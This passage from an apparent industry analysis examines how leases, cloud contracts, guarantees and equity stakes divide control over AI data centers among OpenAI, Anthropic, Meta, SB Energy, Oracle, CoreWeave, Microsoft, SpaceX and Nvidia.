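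| Maintenance | Maintains its own servers and gets notice of work on the building | Schedules and carries out work on power and cooling |
| Outages | Gets a credit against the rent and may leave after repeated failures | Restores power and cooling |
| Expansion | May hold an option or a right of first refusal on new space | Decides whether and when to build more |
| Subletting | May share the space with its own affiliates | Has to approve an outside subtenant |
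| Default | Has a fixed time to pay after receiving a notice | May then end the lease and find another tenant |

Design changes will probably cause the most trouble, because a 20-year lease outlasts several generations of chips. If servers last five years, OpenAI will fill each Ohio building with servers four times. Jensen Huang promised that OpenAI could upgrade the site repeatedly as new generations of chips arrive, but SB Energy owns the racks and the cooling. OpenAI can design each building to suit the machines of 2028, but by 2038 it may want racks that draw several times as much power. Unless the lease covers that change, SB Energy will decide whether to allow it, because it holds residual control. OpenAI would still have leverage, since it provides nearly all of SB Energy's rental income.

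The parties usually cover outages in a service level agreement, which sets measurable targets and a penalty for missing them. A target of 99.99% availability allows about 53 minutes a year without power. The terms can be very specific, and one data center lease published by Law Insider has a separate exhibit for backup power specifications. SB Energy told investors that it expects income from service level agreements as well as leases, so OpenAI seems to be paying it to run the buildings as well as for the space.

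A credit against the rent may be poor compensation, though. At SB Energy's average rent, one Ohio building would cost OpenAI about $3 million a day. The servers inside would cost nearly $7 million a day, assuming Epoch AI's cost estimate and a five-year life. Even a refund of the full day's rent would cover less than half the cost of the idle servers, before counting the delay to a training run.

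If OpenAI ever has more capacity than it needs, it might want to sublet a building to another AI developer. A site owner with the usual right to approve subtenants could refuse. The owner would mainly care whether the subtenant can pay, but it could also use that right to keep out a competitor of one of its own investors.

Of these decisions, what happens after a default is the best documented. If Vela misses a payment in Ohio, the landlord must send it a notice and give it time to pay, according to Perera, though SB Energy redacted the length of that period in the public filing. If OpenAI abandoned the site, SB Energy would first look for another tenant at the same price and then try to sell, people familiar with the deal told reporters. Nvidia, which guarantees part of the value of the first buildings, could limit SB Energy's choice by taking over a lease or demanding a sale, according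 to Nvidia's filing as reported in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee* (Avcioglu, 2026).

### OpenAI as tenant and shareholder

OpenAI also owns part of its landlord, SB Energy. OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in the company in January 2026, and OpenAI expects to hold a single-digit percentage of the shares after the listing. SB Energy gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. The Wall Street Journal, citing the draft prospectus, reported that the warrants were worth $3.6 billion when granted in January and $5.5 billion at the end of June.

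OpenAI's warrants have probably lost value since June. Quartr lists a $1.2 billion loss from revaluing warrants over the first nine months of 2026, compared with the $1.9 billion that OpenAI's warrants had gained by June. If the whole loss came from OpenAI's warrants, they were worth about $4.8 billion at the end of September.

Reports differ on which lease the warrants were for. The Next Web's headline, *SB Energy gave OpenAI $5.5bn in warrants to sign a 20-year lease*, ties them to a 20-year lease, the length of the Ohio leases. w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq* (2026), citing the prospectus, ties them to OpenAI's decision to become the main tenant in Milam County. The dates support w.media's account. SB Energy granted the warrants in January, the same month OpenAI signed the Milam County lease. OpenAI did not sign in Ohio until August.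 SoftBank's lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2026) also describe the Milam County lease as part of the January investment.

SB Energy accounts for the warrants as a discount on OpenAI's rent. When SB Energy granted them, they were worth roughly a tenth of what the Milam County lease is expected to bring in, which is about $37 billion in total. The $37 billion estimate is based on the average across SB Energy's contracts of about $49 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the Cosmos figure.

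They also affect how OpenAI behaves as a tenant. OpenAI can use one batch once SB Energy sets the price of its initial share offering, and later batches depend on SB Energy reaching certain market values. The Ohio leases gave SB Energy eight gigawatts of new contracts, which make those values easier to reach, so OpenAI gained from signing them in a way that an ordinary tenant would not. For the same reason, it has less to gain from negotiating lower rent. If OpenAI owned 5% of SB Energy and negotiated a $1 billion reduction, it would lose only about $50 million through its shares, but it could lose far more if the reduction kept SB Energy below one of the required market values.

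SoftBank's position is more awkward because it controls SB Energy, rents the Cosmos campus from it and is a major investor in OpenAI. If SB Energy lowers OpenAI's rent, SoftBank loses money as the landlord's owner but recovers some of it as an investor in the tenant. Lenders and outside shareholders with money only in SB Energy recover nothing. According to Perera, SB Energy warns in its November amendment that its directors could have divided loyalties when enforcing a lease against a related party, meaning a tenant with close ties to the company. All of its signed data center leases are with such tenants.

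Sam Altman was also an early personal investor in SB Energy, according to Mint's *SB Energy heads for IPO*. If he still has the shares, he runs the tenant, OpenAI, and also profits from the landlord's success. SB Energy's promise to buy at least $50 million of OpenAI's software and services through 2028 is too small to matter much next to rent of billions of dollars a year.

OpenAI has influence over SB Energy as its largest customer, although its shares do not give it control. SB Energy tells investors that it is "substantially dependent" on OpenAI, which accounts for more than 99% of its contracted capacity. A 900-megawatt site in Scurry County, Texas, could reduce that dependence, but the site had no customer when SB Energy drafted its prospectus.

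### Two accounting tests of control

US accounting rules define control in two ways, and different companies can meet the two definitions for the same campus. Under the leasing standard, ASC 842, a contract contains a lease, rather than only services, if the customer controls the use of an identified asset for a period of time. The customer has that control if it directs how and for what purpose the asset is used and gets substantially all the economic benefits of using it. If the supplier can easily substitute another asset and would profit from doing so, there is no identified asset and therefore no lease.

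OpenAI's arrangement in Ohio very likely qualifies as a lease. Each contract appears to cover a particular building, which SB Energy could hardly exchange for another. OpenAI gets the building's whole capacity and decides what its machines do. SB Energy's work on the cooling doesn't change this, because the standard treats running and maintaining an asset as separate from deciding its purpose. SB Energy takes the same view, since it plans to deduct the cost of the Milam County warrants from its lease revenue. Once each lease begins, OpenAI has to record the right to use the building as an asset and the rent it owes as a liability.

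A customer that buys processing time on whichever machines the provider picks would fail the test. Anthropic has begun to move from that kind of contract towards leases. Its partners will buy land, build data centers and run them, and Anthropic will lease the computing power directly, according to *Anthropic Says It's Building Its Own Data Centers* (2026), a stock commentary from finanzen.at. The commentary puts Anthropic's agreed lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years.

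The consolidation standard, ASC 810, determines which company must include another company's assets and debts in its accounts. Normally it is the company that holds most of the votes. A different rule applies to a variable interest entity, which is a company that has too little equity to carry its own risks or whose shareholders lack the usual powers. The company that must consolidate such an entity is the one that has power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance and also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant to the entity.

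SoftBank consolidates SB Energy because it holds the majority. It reports under international rules, which lead to the same result here as US rules. OpenAI could gain billions from its warrants, but without power over SB Energy's decisions it would not meet the ASC 810 test for consolidation.

The companies that each own a single building in Ohio are a harder case, because they are likely to have large debts and little equity. Their results depend mostly on building on time, borrowing cheaply, keeping the data halls running and finding a new tenant if OpenAI leaves. SB Energy makes most of the decisions about these matters. What OpenAI trains in a building hardly affects the owner's results as long as OpenAI pays its rent.

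Accountants could therefore correctly conclude both that OpenAI controls the use of a building and that SB Energy controls the company that owns it. Those conclusions would not establish who may inspect the servers or stop a training run.

### Meta's Hyperion: the tenant builds and manages

At Hyperion, its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, Meta kept the work that OpenAI leaves to SB Energy. Under terms that Meta and Blue Owl announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of a joint company and Meta owns 20%. Each side pays its share of the cost of the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, which is about $27 billion excluding servers. Meta contributed the land and the construction it had already begun. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion back.

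Meta manages the construction and then the property, and it rents the whole campus from the joint company. The leases initially run for four years, with options to extend. To make such short leases acceptable to investors, Meta gave the joint company a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than an agreed sum, Meta must cover the shortfall up to a cap.

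Several differences may explain why Meta and Blue Owl could make a joint company work when OpenAI and SoftBank could not. Meta had chosen the site and started building before Blue Owl's funds invested, so the partners did not have to agree on a location. Meta's credit is also strong enough for investors to rely on its guarantee, whereas OpenAI needed a guarantee from Nvidia. Blue Owl's funds wanted a return on their money, while SoftBank also had its own sites to promote.

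The short leases also let Meta record a much smaller liability than it would for a 20-year lease, because under ASC 842 a tenant counts an optional extension only if it is reasonably certain to use it. Meta also does not consolidate the joint company. Critics can object that Meta builds the campus, manages it and bears part of the loss if its value falls, which looks a lot like the control that ASC 810 describes. In Meta's favor, a property manager carries out decisions that the owners may have the right to make, and the majority owner may decide the questions that most affect the campus's value, such as whether to sell it. Whether Meta should consolidate the company depends on which activities matter most. Meta's choice to renew or leave after four years could matter more than any of them, but it is not obvious that a tenant's option to leave gives it the power to direct the company that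 owns the campus.

Meta has to consult fewer parties than OpenAI does in daily operation. Its managers can plan a cooling upgrade with the staff who choose the chips, although a major change may still need Blue Owl's consent. The investors also depend on Meta, because if it left, Blue Owl's funds would probably need a new manager for the campus as well as a new tenant.

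## Cloud contracts: who runs the chips and allots the capacity

OpenAI and Meta rent buildings in Ohio and Louisiana and bring their own machines. Under a cloud contract, the provider normally owns the machines, and the AI developer's staff may never visit the site. They log in remotely to load data and start training runs.

The provider owns the chips and controls whatever the contract doesn't cover, so the developer must obtain any control it wants by contract. How much it gets varies widely. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave leaves CoreWeave almost no say over the machines it has set aside, while Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX will soon let SpaceX take its machines back on 90 days' notice.

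### Abilene, link by link

The Abilene campus belongs to a joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, an investment firm. Oracle leases the campus from the venture and supplies the computers, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them.

The venture makes the usual decisions of a site owner and can refinance or sell the campus. Oracle decides how to install and maintain the computers, including when to take a machine out of service. Oracle could also choose which customer gets which hall if it had not promised the capacity to OpenAI. OpenAI decides what to train, which models to offer the public and how to divide the machines between training models and running them for the public.

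A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it, so OpenAI probably has no direct claim on the venture. If the cooling fails, OpenAI complains to Oracle, and Oracle complains to its landlord. If OpenAI wants racks that need new pipes, Oracle has to agree and then get the venture's consent, and each can ask for money. At the SB Energy campuses, OpenAI negotiates directly with the site owner, so it has one fewer party to satisfy.

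OpenAI could also lose access if Oracle stopped paying rent, because the venture could then end the lease even if OpenAI had paid Oracle on time. Customers in this position often ask the landlord for a non-disturbance agreement, which is a promise to let them stay if their cloud provider defaults on the lease. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI has one at Abilene. The risk is small with a tenant as large as Oracle, but greater with a young cloud firm that has borrowed heavily.

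### Oracle's agreement with OpenAI

Oracle serves OpenAI at several other sites. The two companies' largest agreement covers up to 4.5 gigawatts and is worth a reported $300 billion, according to ERP Today's *Oracle Loads Up on AI Infrastructure*. Press reports put its length at about five years, or an average of about $60 billion a year. This is twice the annual $30 billion that reporters cited in July 2025, perhaps because the earlier figure covered only part of the capacity.

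At $60 billion a year, OpenAI would pay about $13 billion per gigawatt. That matches the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model if the IT equipment lasts only three years, so Oracle could roughly break even on chips that wore out or became obsolete that early. The comparison is approximate because Oracle will deliver the capacity in stages and nobody outside the two companies knows the payment schedule.

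Oracle and OpenAI also reportedly agreed to share cost overruns. Under a plain fixed-price contract, Oracle alone would pay if construction or chips cost more than expected, and OpenAI would have no reason to care how Oracle spent its money. But if a site ran $1 billion over budget and they split the excess equally, OpenAI would pay $500 million for decisions Oracle had made. A customer in that position usually wants the right to see the builder's accounts and approve large changes. The companies have not published the actual split or said whether OpenAI has such rights.

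Oracle's own obligations last much longer than five years. TechRadar's *Oracle reportedly signs major huge cloud data center deals* quotes a quarterly filing that listed $248 billion of additional lease commitments at the end of November 2025, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity. The total had grown 148% in three months. Most of these leases run for 15 to 19 years, so Oracle could owe rent on a building for a decade or more after OpenAI's commitment ends. OpenAI can demand a lower price or leave if compute is plentiful by then, but Oracle will have the stronger position if compute is scarce.

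Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI, though probably less than it did. In September 2026 Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion of contracted revenue not yet earned. OpenAI would account for about 45% of this if the full $300 billion were still outstanding. The same $300 billion would have been about two-thirds of the total a year earlier. Oracle also reported delivering 850 megawatts of new capacity in the quarter. At that pace, it would need about 16 months to deliver 4.5 gigawatts to OpenAI, even if OpenAI received all the new capacity.

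Earlier in 2026, Oracle told investors that in many of its new large AI contracts, customers either pay for the GPUs in advance or buy them and supply them for Oracle to run. It did not name those customers. Oracle still owns the chips if the customer only prepays. A customer that supplies its own chips keeps residual control over them and could presumably move them elsewhere when the contract ends. That arrangement puts Oracle in much the same position as SB Energy, but with more maintenance to do.

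### The contract between CoreWeave and OpenAI

Oracle and OpenAI have kept their contract private, but CoreWeave filed a redacted version of its own OpenAI contract with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Sam Altman and CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, signed that contract, the *Master Services Agreement*, in May 2025. CoreWeave (2025) had announced the deal that March, valuing it at up to $11.9 billion and saying that OpenAI would receive $350 million of CoreWeave stock.

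The contract is for "bare metal" service, meaning the customer gets whole machines and installs its own software on them. CoreWeave operates the chips and servers, and OpenAI is responsible for all the software it installs, which would normally include the scheduler.

| Question | What the published text provides | What the filing omits |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity | OpenAI has exclusive use of a set amount and type of equipment | The amount, type and price, which are in separate order forms |
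| Hardware changes | CoreWeave may substitute equivalent parts but needs OpenAI's written consent to change an agreed specification | The specifications |
| Service levels | CoreWeave gives at least five business days' notice of planned maintenance, or 24 hours if the work is critical | The availability targets and any penalties |
| Subcontractors | OpenAI has to approve outside companies that take on a core part of the service | The names of those it has approved |
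| Assignment | Either company may transfer the whole contract to an affiliate or to a buyer of its business, but otherwise needs the other's consent | A passage that may add conditions |
| Termination | Either company may end the contract if the other becomes insolvent or fails to correct a serious breach | The time allowed for correction and what OpenAI would owe after failing to pay |

The order forms could change much of this, because they override the main agreement wherever the two conflict.

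If OpenAI asks for a new feature, CoreWeave must provide it unless that is impracticable, and may charge its costs plus a margin similar to the one on its other services. This clause seems meant to prevent the hold-up problem that Grossman, Hart and Moore analyzed, because it stops CoreWeave from using OpenAI's dependence to charge whatever it likes. The two companies still have to agree on the details, and if CoreWeave refuses a request, they must meet within ten days to find an alternative.

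The published text has no clause on priority and mostly doesn't need one, because only OpenAI may use the machines and it ranks its own jobs. But priority matters before the machines arrive. CoreWeave also promised Meta exclusive use of reserved equipment in a separate contract, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that CoreWeave agreed in April 2026 to supply Anthropic. If CoreWeave received only half the chips it had ordered, it would have to choose among customers who compete with one another. The order forms may contain a rule for this, but if they don't, CoreWeave decides.

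Although CoreWeave owns the machines, its contract gives it very little right to know what OpenAI is doing on them. It may look at OpenAI's data only when the law requires it, and only after giving written notice. It may collect operating statistics, such as error rates and the share of capacity in use, but not in enough detail to reveal the data.

The published text gives neither company a general right to audit the other. OpenAI may ask about CoreWeave's security measures and test them by trying to break in, as long as it hands over the results. CoreWeave has no matching right to test OpenAI's software. An appendix on security standards could contain audit rights, but its text is missing from the filing.

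CoreWeave has little power to enforce its acceptable use policy. OpenAI has to follow the policy, but CoreWeave cannot end the contract over a violation, or even over unlawful use of the service. Its only remedy is an indemnity, under which OpenAI covers CoreWeave's losses if a third party brings a claim. The contract's limit on damages does not apply in that case, so a large lawsuit could cost OpenAI a great deal, but a violation that leads to no claim costs it nothing under the contract. The weak enforcement was probably deliberate, because the contract's list of documents whose serious violation counts as a breach leaves out the acceptable use policy.

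CoreWeave may suspend the service to obey a law enforcement order, an injunction or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over it. The only other grounds are an outage that both companies have planned, an event beyond CoreWeave's control such as a natural disaster, OpenAI's failure to pay an undisputed bill, and a request from OpenAI. CoreWeave therefore can't suspend the service just because it suspects that a workload is dangerous. When it does suspend service, it has to tell OpenAI at once and restore the service as soon as it can. If OpenAI wants to challenge a law enforcement order, CoreWeave has to cooperate with reasonable requests for help.

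Ending the contract takes longer still. OpenAI must warn CoreWeave if it expects to be unable to pay within the next four months. If CoreWeave terminates the contract over unpaid bills, it must still serve OpenAI through a transition period, provided OpenAI meets a condition that the filing omits. CoreWeave may then sell the machines or assign them to another customer, and it deducts the proceeds from what OpenAI owes.

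OpenAI probably got such favorable terms because few other customers could order on this scale. A small company renting a few dozen GPUs usually has to accept the provider's standard terms, which often allow suspension for misuse.

### Microsoft's changing rights over OpenAI's compute

CoreWeave's contract covers only CoreWeave's machines, whereas Microsoft once controlled OpenAI's dealings with every other supplier. Microsoft held an exclusive right to build for OpenAI from 2019 until January 2025, when a right of first refusal replaced it.

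A right of first refusal is much weaker than a veto, because OpenAI would get its capacity whether Microsoft supplied it or declined. The right can still discourage other suppliers, who may spend months preparing an offer and then lose the business to Microsoft.

Microsoft also kept some control over what OpenAI could run on other companies' machines. It had approved the additional capacity "primarily for research and training of models", according to the statement quoted in Cyprus Mail. Microsoft also retained the exclusive right through 2030 to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which businesses pay to use its models. Oracle could therefore own the chips that trained a model but could not host the API for it.

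Microsoft gave up the right of first refusal in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its for-profit business. In the same agreement, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and its API remained exclusive to Microsoft. The two companies loosened that restriction in April 2026, and OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider.

Microsoft had also received a large new purchase commitment when it gave up exclusivity in January 2025. Both times it gave up control over OpenAI's choice of supplier in return for promised revenue. The $250 billion commitment also limits OpenAI, which cannot spend that money elsewhere, but Microsoft can no longer delay an OpenAI deal with a competitor.

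### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic buys from several large suppliers. It began to run out of compute in late 2025 and had to limit free use of its products and raise some prices. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that the company has since signed dozens of contracts with cloud providers, chip makers, data center startups and former cryptocurrency miners. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, led an effort to use chips from Amazon, Google and AMD as well as Nvidia.

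Anthropic disclosed many of the terms in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026. Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion in cloud commitments, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases, in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The total rose to $900.9 billion in an amendment of November 10, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

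Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) lists the amounts as of November 2. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* and the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, describe the conditions:

| Cloud supplier | Amount | Period | How the commitment can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | A serious breach by Google |
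| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | From November 2026 | A serious breach by Microsoft |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either company gives 90 days' notice after an initial period |
| Nscale | $44.6 billion | Until 2033 | Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Until 2034 | $34.9 billion of it lapses if Lambda fails to secure its own lease |

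The SpaceX figure is a maximum, while those for Google, Amazon and Microsoft are minimums. Adding them together makes Anthropic look both more committed and better supplied than it is.

SpaceX is an unusual supplier because its AI subsidiary, formerly called xAI, trains a competing model, Grok. Under the original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. The deal began with all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports that, after several amendments, the fee will reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

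Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the notice period is short because "we might need the compute back", according to *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* (Malik, 2026). The initial periods, during which neither side can cancel, end in January and March 2027. If either side gave notice as soon as it could, the agreements would end between April and June. An unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts suggested that the arrangement would not last beyond mid-2027, according to *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Neither company had reportedly given notice by November 17.

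The 90-day clause applies equally to both companies, but ending the contract would not hurt them equally. Anthropic would have three months to replace the machines. In Epoch AI's records, a new site takes at least a year to reach one gigawatt. SpaceX would lose a lot of revenue, since an unnamed customer, which a Bloomberg source identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But SpaceX would keep the machines and could train Grok on them or rent them to someone else.

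Anthropic may well want to leave first. It bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, which according to the prospectus costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. It plans to replace short-term purchases as its own dedicated sites open. Cape Fear Advisors assumes that Anthropic would drop the SpaceX agreements first, since they are the most expensive per month and the easiest to end.

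However, some of the replacement capacity may arrive late or not at all. About $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments can still be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, and Anthropic expects to pay only about $4.3 billion of that by the end of September 2027. SpaceX could therefore take back its machines before many of those suppliers have theirs running. The firm contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft reduce this risk, but these three suppliers also compete with Anthropic. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through their cloud platforms.

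Having many suppliers gives Anthropic an advantage in allotting capacity, because no single provider sees all of its work. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and does not disclose how it divides the pool. Less than a third of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic cannot move all work freely between suppliers, because software written for Google's chips needs changes before it runs well on Nvidia's. Losing one supplier can therefore disrupt a training run even if Anthropic has spare machines elsewhere.

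### What a month of idle capacity costs

Most of Anthropic's large contracts are take-or-pay, so it owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. According to CNA, a September draft of the prospectus showed that about 80% of the $518 billion then committed could not be canceled or was payable regardless of use. Providers insist on such terms because they have to pay off their chips and, in Oracle's case, pay rent for 15 years or more.

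The SpaceX agreements are short, but Anthropic would owe the full fee of $3.1 billion a month even if customers stopped buying or it paused a training run. Leaving a quarter of the capacity idle for a month would waste $775 million. Leaving all of it idle would waste the whole fee, which is about 55% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic could leave with 90 days' notice, but it would still owe about $9.3 billion for those days.

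Under the Amazon contract, Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and pay Amazon any shortfall, as Mint's *Explained* describes. That averages about $920 million a month over ten years. Unless the contract also sets yearly minimums, a month of low use costs nothing extra if Anthropic makes up for it later. A total spending commitment therefore gives an AI developer more freedom to slow down for a while than a fixed monthly fee does.

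An AI developer with too much capacity might try to rent it out. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave forbids it to resell or lease the service to others without CoreWeave's agreement. OpenAI could still move the machines to less urgent work, such as research that had been waiting for a free cluster, so they would rarely be completely idle. The loss would be the difference between the fee and the value of that work.

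Anthropic had the opposite problem in 2026, when demand exceeded its supply. That could change quickly because, as Kahn points out, many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion on its commitments in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month, slightly more than its average monthly revenue in the third quarter. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $81 billion when it went public, so it could meet these payments through a year of weak demand. But it expects to owe about $450 billion by the end of 2030, more than twice what it held after going public.

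## How chip suppliers, investors and lenders gain influence

Lenders will finance buildings and chips for OpenAI and Anthropic only if they believe somebody will pay for them. A company with good credit or spare cash can reassure the lenders, and it usually wants something in return. Nvidia, for example, has a say in which chips go into the buildings on the Ohio campus and in what happens to them if OpenAI stops paying, though it will not run the campus.

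Companies in this position rely on a few arrangements, often several at once:

| Instrument | What the company gives | What it gets | Decisions it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A promise to cover someone else's loss | A supply deal, a fee or warrants | What happens to the site after a default |
| Equity | Cash | Shares, sometimes with votes or a board seat | Budgets, managers, a sale of the company |
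| Warrant | A large order or a guarantee | The right to buy shares cheaply | How much it buys, and from whom |
| Exclusive supply | Credit or other help in securing the site | A customer that cannot buy elsewhere for that site | Which chips the site uses |
| Loan covenant | A loan | Interest, and promises about how the borrower will behave | New debt, changes to contracts, replacing the operator |

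### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia guarantees OpenAI's leases on the first 4.25 gigawatts and will pay at most $105 billion in total, or about $25 billion per gigawatt. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or fails to pay, Nvidia owes SB Energy the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale. Nvidia disclosed the guarantee on August 17, 2026, in a filing that Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) quotes.

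Nvidia's exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent, according to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*. The sale prices below are invented, and the example assumes that the guaranteed value starts at $105 billion and falls evenly to zero over 20 years:

| When OpenAI defaults | Guaranteed value | Sale price | Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $105 billion | $110 billion | Nothing |
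| At the start | $105 billion | $60 billion | $45 billion |
| After 10 years | $52.5 billion | $60 billion | Nothing |
| After 10 years | $52.5 billion | $20 billion | $32.5 billion |

Under the filing, Nvidia's guarantee on a lease ends if OpenAI terminates that lease on the terms the lease allows. SB Energy would then have to rely on whatever OpenAI owes it for leaving early. Press accounts made the guarantee sound broader. Deutscher wrote that Nvidia would cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI "scraps the lease".

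The promise is also broader than some accounts suggest, such as The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, which describes it as covering only the worth of the buildings. Nvidia guarantees $25 billion per gigawatt, more than the roughly $20 billion per gigawatt that SB Energy plans to spend on its data centers. The guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, which summarizes the contract that Nvidia later published. Nvidia's own explanation also mentions "defined portions of lease and power payments". The guaranteed value therefore seems to depend on what SB Energy has spent and promised to others, as well as on what a buyer might pay for the buildings.

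Nvidia's influence comes mainly from its right to choose what happens after a default. It can take over the lease, require SB Energy to find another tenant, start a sale, or allow the lease to end. It can also delay the choice for up to a year while covering certain project costs. Published accounts of the guarantee and of SB Energy's prospectus do not mention a veto over replacement tenants. Nvidia may not need one, because it could take over the lease and look for a subtenant itself, though SB Energy would normally have to approve the subtenant.

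OpenAI has promised to repay anything Nvidia pays out under its guarantee of OpenAI's rent. This protects Nvidia if OpenAI is solvent but stops paying for buildings it no longer wants. Nvidia could then collect the debt, so OpenAI would gain little by defaulting. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) dismisses the promise because the debt falls due only after OpenAI has failed to pay its rent. That is a good objection if OpenAI is insolvent, since the promise would then give Nvidia hardly any protection.

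The guarantee also ends once OpenAI obtains a "satisfactory credit rating". Until then, OpenAI needs a guarantor for the rest of the campus too, about 3.75 gigawatts. Nvidia alone decides whether to extend its support to that capacity, and if it declines, OpenAI has to find a different guarantor, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank’s SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). Few companies could guarantee this much, so OpenAI will have reason to keep Nvidia's decision in mind when the two negotiate chip prices for other sites.

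### Exclusive supply

In return for its support, Nvidia gets to supply the chips. Nvidia (2026) announced that OpenAI will use its whole data center platform, including ordinary processors and networking as well as GPUs. Its longer explanation adds infrastructure software. The filing allows "limited exceptions", but State of AI notes that Nvidia did not describe them.

Nvidia expects each generation of machines at the site to include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. Four generations over the 20-year lease would bring in $600 billion to $800 billion, while the maximum payment under the guarantee is $105 billion. Only part of the revenue would be profit, but the guarantee still looks favorable to Nvidia if OpenAI survives.

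The revenue estimate may be too high. For 4.25 gigawatts, it comes to between $35 billion and $47 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI puts servers and networks at $26 billion per gigawatt, though future chips may well cost more for the same power. Nvidia also published the estimate on a day when it needed to persuade shareholders that the guarantee was worth the risk.

OpenAI gives up bargaining power by agreeing to use only Nvidia's chips in Ohio. At another site, it could push down Nvidia's price by seeking an offer from AMD or installing more of its own Jalapeno chips. If the exclusivity let Nvidia charge 5% more in Ohio, OpenAI would pay at least $7.5 billion more per generation of chips. The restriction could also hurt OpenAI more over time, since a competitor may have better chips by the 2030s. It is unclear from published accounts whether the exclusivity ends when the guarantee does. If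 it does, a good credit rating would let OpenAI choose other chips as well as borrow at lower rates.

Exclusivity could also affect who gets the site after OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI defaults at the start and two companies want the buildings. One is a cloud company that uses its own chips, whose lease would be worth $95 billion to SB Energy. The other is an AI developer that would buy Nvidia's chips, whose lease would be worth $80 billion. Nvidia would pay SB Energy $10 billion if the cloud company moved in and $25 billion if the developer did, so SB Energy would end up with $105 billion either way. Nvidia would still prefer the developer if it earned more than the extra $15 billion on the chips, or about 10% of the $150 billion it expects from one generation.

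Nvidia would lose that reason if it could sell the same chips to someone else. Chips are probably scarce enough now that it could, but there might be a surplus if OpenAI had just defaulted.

### Shares, votes and board seats

Nvidia is also investing $3 billion in SB Energy. In August it agreed to invest half through a prepaid forward contract, under which an investor pays now and receives shares later. It will buy the other $1.5 billion of shares when SB Energy goes public. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026), one of these deals lets Nvidia buy at 10% below the offering price. If SB Energy were worth $50 billion, the highest valuation that Deutscher mentions, Nvidia would own about 6% of it.

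Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia's $3B Bet On SB Energy Anchors SoftBank Data-Center IPO Push* reports that both halves of Nvidia's investment consist of Class N stock, a new non-voting class. Nvidia will therefore gain from SB Energy's success without helping to choose its directors. Its influence over the Ohio campus will come from the guarantee and the supply agreement. Nvidia also has to wait for the shares. SB Energy was still private in its November filing, and The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO* reported that the listing could be delayed until 2027.

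As SB Energy's majority owner, SoftBank can normally elect the directors, who appoint the managers and approve large projects. OpenAI expects to own less than 10%, too little to elect a director on its own. An investor of that size can still negotiate for a board seat or for an observer, who attends meetings without voting. The private capital firm Ares Management has invested in SB Energy for longer than either Nvidia or OpenAI (Basil, 2026, *SoftBank-backed SB Energy moves closer to public markets with US IPO filing*). It may have negotiated such rights years ago.

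It is not publicly known whether MGX obtained a board seat in the original Stargate company. A seat would have mattered little, because that company never built anything.

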